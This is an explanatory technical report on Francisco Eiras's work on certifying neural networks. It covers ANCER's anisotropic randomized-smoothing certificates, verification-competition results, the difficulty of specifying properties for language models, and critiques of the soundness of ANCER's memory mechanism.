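# Francisco Eiras's work on certified robustness and verification of neural networks

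## Eiras's case for certification and its limits

Francisco Girbal Eiras is a machine-learning researcher who has worked on formal guarantees for neural networks. Neural networks learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by people, and good test scores don't guarantee how they will behave on new inputs. During his doctorate at Oxford, Eiras and his co-authors developed two methods that provide some of these guarantees. ANCER certifies larger regions around an image within which a classifier's prediction stays the same, and ∂-CROWN bounds the errors of networks that solve physics equations. His thesis uses both methods in a general argument about when proof is worth having and why it so often can't be obtained.

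### Adversarial examples and certificates

Most of this research began with the adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but which the classifier now gets wrong. Eiras (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning Models in Vision, Physics, and Language Applications*, defines it through an optimisation problem. Given an image x, an attacker searches for the x′ that makes the classifier most wrong while satisfying ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of the change and ε is a small limit. The images within this limit form the ε-ball around x. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny colour photographs, researchers often use the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 steps on its scale of 255.

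A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each can take 17 settings, the ball holds 17^3,072 images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits, so nobody can test them all. Attack algorithms improve on random sampling by following the slope of the classifier's error uphill, but the error has many local peaks, and the search can stop at one that isn't the highest. A successful attack therefore proves that the classifier is vulnerable at x, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust there.

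A certificate is meant to close that gap by guaranteeing, with a proof, that a network's output keeps a stated property for every input in a stated region. The precise statement of this guarantee is the specification. Manino (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, writes specifications as software engineers do, with a pre-condition and a post-condition: for every x in a set *In*, the output f(x) lies in a set *Out*. For adversarial robustness, *In* is the ε-ball and *Out* contains the outputs that give the original class the top score.

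### Sound, complete, and neither

A certificate can be deterministic or probabilistic. ∂-CROWN produces deterministic certificates, which rest on bounds that hold for every input in the region. ANCER uses random samples, so its certificates are probabilistic and have a small, stated probability of being wrong.

In the rest of this report, a method is sound if its certificates are true, up to any failure probability it states. Eiras uses the word more narrowly, for deterministic methods only, so his thesis classes randomized smoothing, the sampling technique behind ANCER, among "unsound certification methods". He still separates such methods from plain testing, because they must give some guarantee, even if only a probabilistic one.

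A method may also be complete, meaning that it settles every question put to it if given enough time. An incomplete method may abstain. Suppose a classifier scores an image 0.8 for "cat" and 0.3 for the nearest rival. An incomplete method passes the whole ε-ball through the network one layer at a time, and after each layer encloses the possible values in a simple shape that is slightly too big. If the final shape keeps "cat" above 0.6 and the rival below 0.5, the answer cannot change and the method issues a certificate. If the shape lets "cat" fall to 0.4, the method abstains. Some image in the ball may change the answer, or the shape may just be too loose.

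A complete method continues from there, usually by branch and bound. It splits the problem into cases (this neuron is active, this neuron is inactive), bounds each case separately, and stops once it has proved them all or found a counterexample. The number of cases can double with every neuron it splits. The underlying problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that the worst-case running time grows extremely fast with network size. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives this as the reason leading verifiers are usually incomplete on large networks.

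### From self-driving cars to language models

Eiras came to the subject from industry. According to his CV, he was a research engineer from 2018 to 2020 at FiveAI, a British self-driving start-up, where he led the development of motion-planning algorithms. He also contributed to the company's research on provably robust training, according to his University of Oxford profile page. That research included PaRoT (2020), a framework by Edward Ayers, Eiras, Majd Hawasly and Iain Whiteside that lets engineers add robust training to an existing network without rewriting the model. Robust training means training against the worst input in a small region around the original, instead of the original alone.

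Eiras began his doctorate in October 2020 under Philip Torr, Adel Bibi and M. Pawan Kumar, with partial funding from FiveAI, and finished in October 2024. The next month he joined Dynamo AI, where he works on compliance and safety evaluations of language models. His undated CV, which includes papers from 2025, still lists this as his current post. His work has moved from proof to testing, and his thesis helps explain why someone might make that change.

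### The gold standard and the best effort

Eiras describes two routes to trustworthy deployment. The first, which he calls the gold standard, is "certifiable deployment", where a developer has a well-defined specification and a method that can prove the model meets it. The second is "best effort" deployment, where a developer stress-tests the model on hostile or unusual inputs. This gives weaker assurance, since a clean result may just mean that the tests missed something. He still sees value in testing because it scales far better and works where nobody knows how to write the specification. His example is a classifier that should decline to label inputs that aren't natural images, a requirement that is easy enough to test but very hard to define.

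Eiras sees two limits to certification, one of which is scale. Some methods must solve optimisation problems that require too much computation as networks grow, and others run on large networks but certify less and less. He estimates that complete methods can handle networks with up to around 10⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while the largest networks have trillions.

The other limit is the specification itself, which is a problem even for images. One could define robustness in general by requiring that d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ α for all x and x′ in some domain D, where d measures how far apart two outputs are and α is a tolerance. A classifier that gives every image the same label meets this requirement but is useless. The field has settled for a local version, which draws a ball around each image in a test set and reports the percentage of balls in which the answer holds.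 One can prove this, but it covers only the neighbourhoods of those test images.

Eiras thinks even the local version fails for language models. A small change in an image's pixels is a reasonable sign that its meaning is the same, so the model's answer should not change. Text has no comparable measure. Adding "not" to a sentence may reverse the right answer, so a model that ignored the change would be less trustworthy. The way language models work also makes certification difficult, since they accept sequences of any length and generate replies by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Whether a reply is harmful also depends on context, as with the word "shoot", which is fine in a question about photography.

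The "not" example defeats only specifications that require similar outputs for nearby inputs. Language models can still have other precise specifications, such as "never output this password." But the objection seems right for the properties people care about most, such as refusing harmful requests, because nobody has a definition of harm that a verifier could take as input.

His objection holds for properties of that kind, and it is independent of the first limit. Even if a verifier could handle the largest language model, someone would still have to specify the property to prove.

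The thesis closes with three open questions that follow from these limits. Eiras asks how the field can get beyond robustness to small local changes, and admits that he sees no clear path to a global definition. He also asks how verification can scale to the models people use in practice, and how anyone could write formal specifications for language models. He notes that existing attempts at such specifications often rely on a second model as judge, which is itself a black box.

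### What verifiers can handle now

The scaling question has the best public record, because verification researchers hold an annual contest, VNN-COMP. Each tool receives a network, a specification and a time limit, and must either prove the property or produce a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 benchmarks. A year later Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, which combines fast layer-by-layer bounds with branch and bound. These are some of its results:

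| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |

The thesis's figure of 10⁵ parameters now looks too low. On the TinyImageNet network, which has about 36 times as many parameters, the winner settled 177 of 200 verification problems with a limit of 100 seconds each. The organisers had already filtered out easy cases. VGGNet16's 138 million parameters are less impressive than they seem, since some of its 18 specifications let only a single pixel change.

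Architecture matters at least as much as size. Transformers, the design behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound tightly. The vision transformers in the contest are cut down to two or three layers, yet the winner still left 77 of the 200 questions unresolved. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but there is reason to doubt them. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also proved only 35 properties on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where the winner proved 127, and received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

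Those penalties point to a general weakness of deterministic certificates, whose proofs may be sound on paper while the programs that carry them out have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. Rounding is another source of error, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic and real networks don't use it.

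Even networks trained to be easy to certify have limited accuracy and can take a long time to verify. One CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 has an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy, the share of test images the network provably classifies correctly, of 66.0%. At the more common 8/255, the same design reaches 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 verification queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

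### What anyone has certified about language models

A guarantee over every possible prompt is much harder to obtain. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier which can only query the model must, in the worst case, try them all. With the vocabulary of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. A verifier with access to the model's internals can do better, but only if the set of prompts has a compact description, such as a grammar.

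So researchers certify something smaller. The safeNLP benchmark in the table concerns whether a chatbot recognises that a user is asking if it is human, and how a system handles medical queries. Its designers take a sentence, generate rewordings, and use a language model to turn each into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers. They then draw the smallest box around those points and check whether a small classifier gives the whole box the right label. In 662 of 1,080 cases it doesn't. A successful proof covers only the 4,000-parameter classifier, not the much larger model that produced the embeddings. A rewording that nobody generated may also land outside the box, and the box may contain sentences that mean something else, which is Eiras's "not" problem again.

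*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further by trying to certify that the next token from the full GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, stays the same under tiny changes to the input embeddings. At ε = 0.002, the method certifies 40% of 50 samples. It multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor of two, chosen after a factor of 1.5 let some false certificates through. With the larger factor, checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no false certificates in 450 cases. This is encouraging, but the choice of factor rests on those checks, so the result is closer to well-tested bounds than to a deterministic certificate, and it concerns only one token.

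## ANCER: larger certified regions for image classifiers

ANCER certifies a region around an image that can stretch further in some directions than in others. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) presented it as an extension of randomized smoothing, which had mostly been used to certify balls until then. A journal version followed in 2022, with Eiras, Motasem Alfarra and Adel Bibi as joint first authors.

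### Certificates from noise

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to every colour value of an image, has the network label the result, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label. An attacker's small change has little effect on how often each label appears, because the noise is much larger than the change.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this intuition into an exact guarantee. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the network gives the top label with probability p_A, and it gives the runner-up with probability p_B. Then the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within a distance of

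R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Distance here means the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.64. A change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

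The proof is based on the worst case among all networks that fit the known probabilities. If an attacker moves the image by δ, its noisy copies also move by δ. With two classes, the network whose top-label probability falls most under this shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. That probability drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other network with the same p_A has at least this probability after the shift.

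Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top label, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower bound on that label's probability. The certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius stays just under 4σ.

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network, but the method assumes nothing about the network's design. In 2019 it was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size images from ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. The main difficulty is choosing σ, since low noise can't certify large radii and high noise makes the classifier less accurate.

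### Why a ball stops short

A certified ball can't contain any image that the smoothed classifier labels differently from the image at the ball's center. Its radius is therefore at most the distance to the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. If the boundary is close in one direction and far in all the others, the ball is still small.

Cohen and colleagues show that for any change larger than R, some network has exactly the observed probabilities and gives a different answer, so no proof based on the same information can certify changes outside the ball. Certifying them requires a different kind of noise.

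Eiras and colleagues illustrate the possible gain with one CIFAR-10 image. In the two directions where the classifier's score curves most sharply, the best ball is about as good as the best ellipsoid. Replacing one of these with the direction of least curvature lets the ellipsoid reach much further than the ball. They also show altered images that lie outside the ball but inside the ellipsoid, and that look the same as the originals to a person.

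### From a Lipschitz constant to an ellipsoid

ANCER's derivation starts with how fast a classifier's scores can change. A score is L-Lipschitz if it changes by at most L for each unit of distance the input moves. When the input moves by δ, the top score can fall by at most L‖δ‖ and the runner-up can rise by at most L‖δ‖. The top class therefore keeps its lead whenever

‖δ‖ < (top score − runner-up score) / (2L).

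This holds for any norm, but it is only useful with a good value of L, which is very hard to find for an ordinary network. Smoothing solves that problem because averaging over noise limits how abruptly the scores can change, so L depends only on the noise.

Now let each colour value i have its own noise scale σᵢ. The covariance matrix Σ has the squares of these scales on its diagonal, and distance is measured relative to the noise:

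‖δ‖_Σ = √(δ₁²/σ₁² + … + δₙ²/σₙ²).

A change of 0.1 counts for more where the noise is smaller. Eiras and colleagues prove that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score has L = 1 in this norm. The steepest possible case is again a network with a flat boundary, which outputs 1 on one side and 0 on the other. As the input crosses that boundary, the smoothed score follows Φ, the bell curve's cumulative function. Applying Φ⁻¹ turns this curve into a straight line with slope 1.

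Putting L = 1 into the general condition gives the certificate:

‖δ‖_Σ < r, where r = ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This region is an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths σᵢr. When all the noise scales are equal, it becomes Cohen and colleagues' ball.

The mathematics allows the ellipsoid to point in any direction, but ANCER aligns its axes with the individual colour values to save computation. Rumezhak, Eiras, Torr and Bibi dropped this restriction in a follow-up called RANCER. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) cites RANCER in its work on uneven noise.

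ANCER also has a version for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. It draws the noise for each colour value uniformly between −λᵢ and λᵢ. The smoothed scores then have L = ½ in the matching norm, so the prediction stays the same while |δ₁|/λ₁ + … + |δₙ|/λₙ is less than p_A − p_B. This region is a stretched cross-polytope, a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three.

### An example in two dimensions

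If an image has only two colour values, the noise scales are 0.5 and 2, and the top two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, then r is 1.28. The certified ellipse therefore has half-axes of 0.64 and 2.56, and the largest ball that fits inside it has a radius of 0.64.

To compare regions of different shapes, Eiras and colleagues use a proxy radius, r · (σ₁σ₂…σₙ)^(1/n), which is proportional to the n-th root of the volume. In the example it is 1.28 × √(0.5 × 2) = 1.28, the radius of a circle with the same area as the ellipse. Volume is a debatable measure of safety, but a ball's proxy radius is its ordinary radius, so it is easy to compare with older results.

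Equal noise of 0.5 in both directions would give a circular certificate of radius 0.64, with a quarter of the ellipse's area. Raising the noise to 1 would double the radius to 1.28, giving the circle the same area as the ellipse and twice its reach in the ellipse's narrow direction. On these numbers, the larger circle looks like the better certificate.

But both comparisons assume that the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1 under either kind of noise, when in practice they change. If the nearest boundary lies in the first direction, equal noise of 1 pushes more copies across it, and p_A falls. Uneven noise can keep p_A high if it is small in that direction and larger in the other. So whether ANCER helps depends on the network and the image.

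### Choosing the noise for each image

Choosing the noise separately for each input is called data-dependent smoothing. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) had already done this with isotropic noise. An image far from every boundary can tolerate more noise than one close to a boundary, so the method adjusts σ for each image to maximize its certified radius.

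ANCER starts from their solution and then lets the noise scales differ, which gives it 3,072 numbers to choose for a CIFAR-10 image. It looks for the scales that maximise the proxy radius, subject to the condition that the ellipsoid still covers the best isotropic ball:

maximise r · (σ₁σ₂…σₙ)^(1/n), with the smallest σᵢr at least as large as the best isotropic radius.

Raising a noise scale enlarges the second factor but may reduce r by making the classifier less confident. The exact problem is hard to solve, so ANCER solves an easier one that adds a reward for a larger enclosed ball and keeps every noise scale at or above the isotropic starting value. The resulting certified region is likely to contain the isotropic ball, but this isn't guaranteed because r can shrink.

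The search takes 100 steps of Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, and estimates r from 100 noisy copies at each step. It uses these rough estimates only to choose the noise, and Cohen and colleagues' procedure then computes the certificate from 100,000 samples. Because neighbouring images can receive different noise, ANCER also stores earlier predictions to stop certificates from contradicting one another.

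Eiras and colleagues tested whether one uneven noise pattern could work for every image. They averaged the noise scales that ANCER had chosen across CIFAR-10 and used the average for every input. On one network, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 21%, compared with 35% for ordinary fixed noise and 41% for ANCER. So it seems the scales must be chosen separately for each image. ANCER tends to put the most noise on background pixels, and for some images its largest scale is about five times its smallest.

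### Results in 2021 and 2022

The experiments compare three ways of certifying the same networks: fixed noise, isotropic noise chosen for each image, and ANCER. They cover the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 500 ImageNet images. The networks were trained with earlier methods. Cohen and colleagues' method trains on noisy images, SmoothAdv adds adversarial examples, and MACER trains directly for larger certified radii. The team used published networks for ImageNet but trained smaller ones for CIFAR-10 because it lacked the computing power for the original design.

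Each cell below gives certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5, then at radius 1.0:

| Dataset and training | Fixed noise | Isotropic, per image | ANCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cohen | 51%, 27% | 62%, 39% | 77%, 53% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 55%, 32% | 63%, 40% | 73%, 48% |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 59%, 37% | 66%, 40% | 67%, 34% |
| ImageNet, Cohen | 56%, 41% | 59%, 46% | 70%, 62% |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 59%, 44% | 62%, 53% | 66%, 62% |

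These figures count only the ball inside each ellipsoid, not the rest of the volume ANCER certifies. The gains are large on the Cohen-trained networks. On ImageNet, ANCER classifies 70% of the images correctly and, to the nearest percent, certifies as many at radius 0.5. The average proxy radius on the Cohen-trained CIFAR-10 networks was also larger, at 1.77 compared with 1.12 for isotropic noise chosen per image.

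The fixed-noise baseline is stronger than it was in 2019, when Cohen and colleagues reported at best 49% and 37% on ImageNet at these two radii. This is probably because Eiras and colleagues combine results from networks trained at several noise levels. They do so for all three methods, so the comparison within the table is fair, but the percentages are hard to compare with those in papers that use one noise level at a time.

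ANCER is weaker on networks trained with MACER, where it certifies fewer images than fixed noise at radii of 1.0, 1.5 (15% against 24%) and 2.0 (11% against 14%). The paper says that choosing noise per image beats fixed noise "across the board", but these results contradict that. ANCER's enclosed ball is the best of the three on only 50% of images for MACER-trained networks, compared with 83% for Cohen-trained ones. MACER already trains for large radii at a given noise level, which may leave less to gain from changing the noise afterwards.

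With MACER, ANCER still raised the average certified radius from 0.970 under fixed noise to 1.136. Since it certified fewer images at mid-range radii, the increase suggests that a small group of images had radii well above 2.5. The average is therefore a poor measure of how the radius changed for a typical image.

The ℓ1 results are mixed too. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ1 radius 0.5, ANCER certifies 84%, compared with 82% for isotropic noise chosen per image and 75% for fixed noise. On ImageNet, its average radius is 0.730 against 0.729, so the enclosed region hardly grew, even though the average proxy radius more than doubled, from 0.729 to 1.513.

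Limited computing power also restricted the ℓ1 tests to three noise levels, while the original method used up to 15. This matters at larger radii, where ANCER certifies far fewer images. At ℓ1 radius 1.5, it certifies only 6% of CIFAR-10 images, while *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 50.3% for the original uniform-noise method. ANCER's claim to the best ℓ1 results of its time therefore holds only at small radii.

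### Why the enclosed ball grew

Oddly, maximising volume produced larger balls than maximising the ball directly. Eiras examines this in his thesis by splitting the ball's radius into two factors, the smallest noise scale and the gap r. ANCER starts where the isotropic method stops, so it may have done better only because it had more time to optimise. To test this, he ran the isotropic method for another 100 steps on a SmoothAdv network for CIFAR-10.

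The noise scales of the two methods were similar, but ANCER's gaps were much larger. Eiras concludes that uneven noise fits the decision boundaries better and makes the smoothed classifier more confident. The test rules out extra optimisation time as the main cause, at least for this network. It is less clear why confidence rises, since ANCER can only add noise to its isotropic starting point, and extra noise would normally make a classifier less confident.

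### Running times

Certifying one ImageNet image took 109.5 seconds with fixed noise, 136.0 with isotropic noise chosen per image, and 147.0 with ANCER. For the small CIFAR-10 network the times were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.7 seconds. Most of the time goes to the 100,000 samples that all three methods need, so the extra time for ANCER is modest.

The difference in running time is much larger for someone who only wants a prediction. With fixed noise, a user can skip the certificate and take a vote among the classifier's predictions for 100 noisy copies of the image, which took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image. ANCER users can't skip the certificate, because the method's memory procedure requires a certified region for every input. Each prediction therefore takes as long as a certificate, and Eiras and colleagues recommend ANCER for offline use, where speed isn't critical.

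### Certified accuracy since ANCER

Much of the later progress has come from better networks inside the smoothed classifier. Diffusion-denoised smoothing uses an image-generating model to remove most of the noise before classification. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that this approach, with fixed noise, certifies 64.4% of ImageNet images at ℓ2 radius 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) raises these figures to 74% and 64%, slightly above ANCER's best of 70% and 62%. Its method needs no memory of past inputs.

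On CIFAR-10, ANCER's 77% at radius 0.5 is still well above the 57.0% that Sun and colleagues report for diffusion-denoised smoothing with fixed noise. Their figure comes from a single noise level and 10,000 samples per image, so the real gap is probably smaller. Their own method also chooses the noise for each image, but it certifies that choice with a second smoothed classifier, so it needs no memory. On ImageNet, it reaches 60.6% and 48.0% at the same two radii, which is below the best fixed-noise results, but one model now works reasonably well at both small and large radii.

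For ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports 84.3% at radius 0.5 and 82.0% at 1.0, compared with 84% and 63% for ANCER. The two sets of figures don't offer the same assurance, because its method replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image, while ANCER's certificates come from samples of the network itself.

Other researchers avoid noise by building networks whose Lipschitz constant is small by design, which gives deterministic certificates. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this approach to a billion parameters and beats earlier Lipschitz networks on nearly every CIFAR-10 measure. The exception is ℓ2 radius 108/255 (about 0.42), where an older network, AOL, certifies 49.0%. That is lower than the smoothing results at radius 0.5, but the certificate has no sampling error and doesn't require thousands of noisy copies of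 each image.

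## Whether ANCER's certificates can be relied on

A certificate from randomized smoothing assumes that the classifier uses the same noise distribution on the original image and the altered one. ANCER breaks this assumption because it searches for new noise scales for each image. Suppose it certifies an image x as "cat" with the scales Σₓ. The proof guarantees that any x′ inside the ellipsoid also gets the label "cat" under Σₓ. But if someone submits x′, ANCER cannot identify the original image, so it picks new scales for x′, and the most frequent label under those scales could be "dog".

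Eiras and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their remedy, which they adapt from Alfarra and colleagues, is a memory of past certificates.

### How the memory works

For each new image, ANCER chooses the noise, finds a label and computes an ellipsoid. It then checks every stored image that has a different label. If the new image lies inside one of their regions, ANCER abstains. If the new image lies outside those regions but its ellipsoid overlaps one, ANCER shrinks the ellipsoid until the two no longer overlap. It then stores the image, its label and its region.

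The overlap test is fairly cheap. ANCER first draws a ball around each ellipsoid, and if the balls are apart, so are the ellipsoids. Otherwise it searches for a number t between 0 and 1 that makes

K(t) = 1 − Σᵢ dᵢ² t(1 − t) / (tβᵢ² + (1 − t)αᵢ²)

negative. Here dᵢ is the difference between the two images in colour value i, and αᵢ and βᵢ are the half-axes of the stored and new ellipsoids. A negative value proves that the regions are separate.

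When a new ellipsoid must shrink to avoid a stored one, ANCER replaces it with a ball. Eiras explains that the largest ellipsoid that avoids the stored one is hard to find. The ball stops just short of the stored region and is no wider than the new ellipsoid at its narrowest, so a single overlap removes all the extra reach gained from uneven noise. The formula for the ball also wrongly limits the radius by an entry of the matrix that defines the ellipsoid, instead of by the half-axis, which is one over the square root of that entry. The accompanying text describes the right ball, but code that followed the formula literally could certify points outside the ellipsoid.

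Once ANCER has stored a region, an attacker can't give a later image inside it a different label, but might still make ANCER abstain. The memory would enforce this rule even for a region drawn at random, because ANCER abstains whenever there is a conflict. The smoothing proof applies only to predictions made with the stored noise, which ANCER doesn't reuse.

### When the altered image arrives first

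Suppose a clean image x and another image x′ are 0.4 apart. If ANCER processed each separately, it would label x "cat" with a certified ball of radius 0.5 and x′ "dog" with a ball of radius 0.3. If x arrives first, x′ falls inside the ball around x and ANCER abstains on x′. If x′ arrives first, the memory is empty and ANCER returns "dog". When x then arrives, it is outside the ball around x′, but the two balls overlap, so ANCER cuts the radius for x from 0.5 to just under 0.1. If the radius for x′ had been larger than 0.4, ANCER would have abstained on x.

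No certificate is false whichever image arrives first, but if the altered image does, the attack has succeeded. This seems to me the method's most serious weakness, because attackers send altered images and the clean original may never arrive. With fixed noise, the certificate around x holds whether or not anyone submits x, whereas ANCER's protection starts only once the system has certified x. ANCER's certified accuracy is therefore the share of test images that the method would protect if the originals came first.

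### The cost of remembering

Memory use and the time for each new check both grow in proportion to the number of images. At four bytes per number, an image and its noise scales take up about 25 kilobytes for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 megabytes for ImageNet at the usual resolution, so a million ImageNet inputs would need 1.2 terabytes.

Eiras and colleagues suggest clearing the memory whenever the developer updates the model, and speeding up the search with k-d trees, a data structure for finding nearby points. Clearing the memory is reasonable, since the old certificates no longer apply after an update. But k-d trees usually lose most of their advantage in thousands of dimensions. By 2024 Eiras was more pessimistic, and in his thesis he describes the memory requirement as a critical limitation that severely restricts deployment.

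In the 2021 paper, the team responds to the concern about the order of inputs by reporting that overlaps were rare and their effect on the results "almost negligible". They never found a test image inside the stored region of another class. For a fair comparison with methods that need no memory, they also report "worst-case" figures, in which ANCER abstains whenever two certified regions intersect.

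That is a good defence of the benchmark numbers but a much weaker one of the system in use, because the test images are ordinary photographs that nobody chose to cause conflicts, while an attacker would choose inputs close to the images that matter.

### The objection from high dimensions

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) found that, without a memory, the noise level can hardly vary between inputs if the certificates are to hold. In many dimensions, random noise has an almost constant length. For CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35, while noise of 0.45 has a length of about 24.9. A network could distinguish the two almost perfectly and label the same image differently under each. Its label probabilities at x under one noise level therefore give little information about its answer under another.

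The same paper gives a limit on how far apart the two noise levels can be. If the top label has a probability of 0.999 on CIFAR-10, no certificate is possible when the noise at the second point is below 95.3% of the noise at the first. For ImageNet the limit is 99.4%. These are only necessary conditions, and at any useful distance the levels must be even closer.

Súkeník and colleagues also built a method that stays within the limit. It sets the noise level for each image from the image's average distance to its 20 nearest training images, and the level changes by only about 1% or 2% per unit of distance. The method did better than constant noise at low noise levels but generally worse at 0.5, and numerical problems kept it from working on ImageNet.

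They conclude that the per-image approach of Alfarra and colleagues and of ANCER "is not valid". I think this is right for the version without memory, because each certificate relies on a proof that doesn't cover the classifier in use. The version with memory enforces agreement by abstaining and shrinking regions, so the limits on noise don't apply to it and their conclusion doesn't refute it.

They object to memory on practical grounds that also apply to ANCER. They argue that Alfarra and colleagues' fix inherits the problems of an earlier method by Wang and colleagues, which divides the input space into regions of constant noise. An attacker could manipulate the order of inputs, and restarting the system would erase its protection. Their example is a face-recognition camera at a secure building, which would have to keep the same memory for its whole working life.

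### UCAN's attempt to do without memory

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* presents UCAN, a 2025 method that also uses uneven noise. Its certificate comes from a change of variables. If a ball is safe under equal noise, stretching the noise stretches the ball into an ellipsoid. UCAN can use a fixed pattern with less noise in the centre of the image, one learned pattern for a whole dataset, or a small network that generates noise for each image. The first two have no soundness problem, because every input gets the same noise.

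The third, per-image version gives the best results, and the paper argues that it is sound without memory because the noise depends only on the clean image. The theorem holds if the noise stays fixed while an attacker changes the image. But UCAN's prediction algorithm regenerates the noise from whatever image it receives, and a deployed system can't recover the clean original. As far as I can see, this version therefore has the same gap as ANCER without memory.

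These are the certified accuracies for the per-image version and ANCER at three ℓ2 radii:

| Dataset and method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, UCAN | 81% | 77% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10, ANCER as UCAN's paper quotes it | 67% | 34% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10, ANCER's best | 77% | 53% | 17% |
| ImageNet, UCAN | 62% | 58% | 50% |
| ImageNet, ANCER as UCAN's paper quotes it | 66% | 62% | 44% |
| ImageNet, ANCER's best | 70% | 62% | 44% |

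For CIFAR-10, the UCAN paper quotes ANCER's results on MACER-trained networks, which are ANCER's weakest at most radii. UCAN's results are still better than ANCER's best, by a wide margin at radius 2.0, though the two methods used different networks.

I would be cautious about that margin. UCAN's generator also shifts the average colour values, and the paper reports large shifts that compensate for the heavy noise. The generator receives the clean image, so the shift could in principle encode a hint about the label. The certificate assumes that this hint survives the attack, but in practice the generator would receive only the altered image. Nobody seems to have tested how much of the gain comes from this.

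### Whether volume matters

ANCER searches for certified regions with a large volume. The proxy radius expresses this volume on the scale of an ordinary radius. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, a proxy radius 1% larger means a volume about 2 × 10¹³ times larger, but the nearest adversarial example may be no further away. If an ellipsoid shrinks by half along one axis and grows by 1% along all the others, its proxy radius rises by almost 1%, even though an attacker needs only half as large a change along the short axis to leave the region.

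The case for volume is that a ball doesn't show the shape of the safe region. Eiras and colleagues are right that a ball's radius depends only on the closest adversary, and so can't show which other changes are harmless. The shape could be useful to an engineer who knows what disturbances to expect. If a camera mostly adds noise to the background, it helps to know that the classifier tolerates large changes there. But then the engineer should check whether the region contains those disturbances, which can't be determined from its volume.

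The ANCER paper has a better criterion, which counts one certificate as superior to another only if its region completely contains the other's. Under this criterion, a larger volume can't make up for a shorter axis. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* uses the same volume measure as ANCER but describes it as an auxiliary metric, not a formal guarantee, which seems right.

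In his thesis, Eiras concedes that the practical relevance of robustness beyond the worst case "is not fully clear". He writes that larger regions may reveal something about how a classifier makes decisions, but that it is uncertain whether they make physical systems safer.

### Rotated ellipsoids

RANCER, the 2023 follow-up to ANCER, lets the ellipsoid rotate. Suppose the decision boundary in two dimensions is a straight line at 45 degrees to the axes. The largest ellipse with horizontal and vertical axes that fits on one side is a circle, so ANCER does no better than a method limited to circles. A rotated ellipse can stretch along the boundary without limit. In an image, rotation means the noise in different colour values can be correlated, for example by making neighbouring pixels brighter or darker together.

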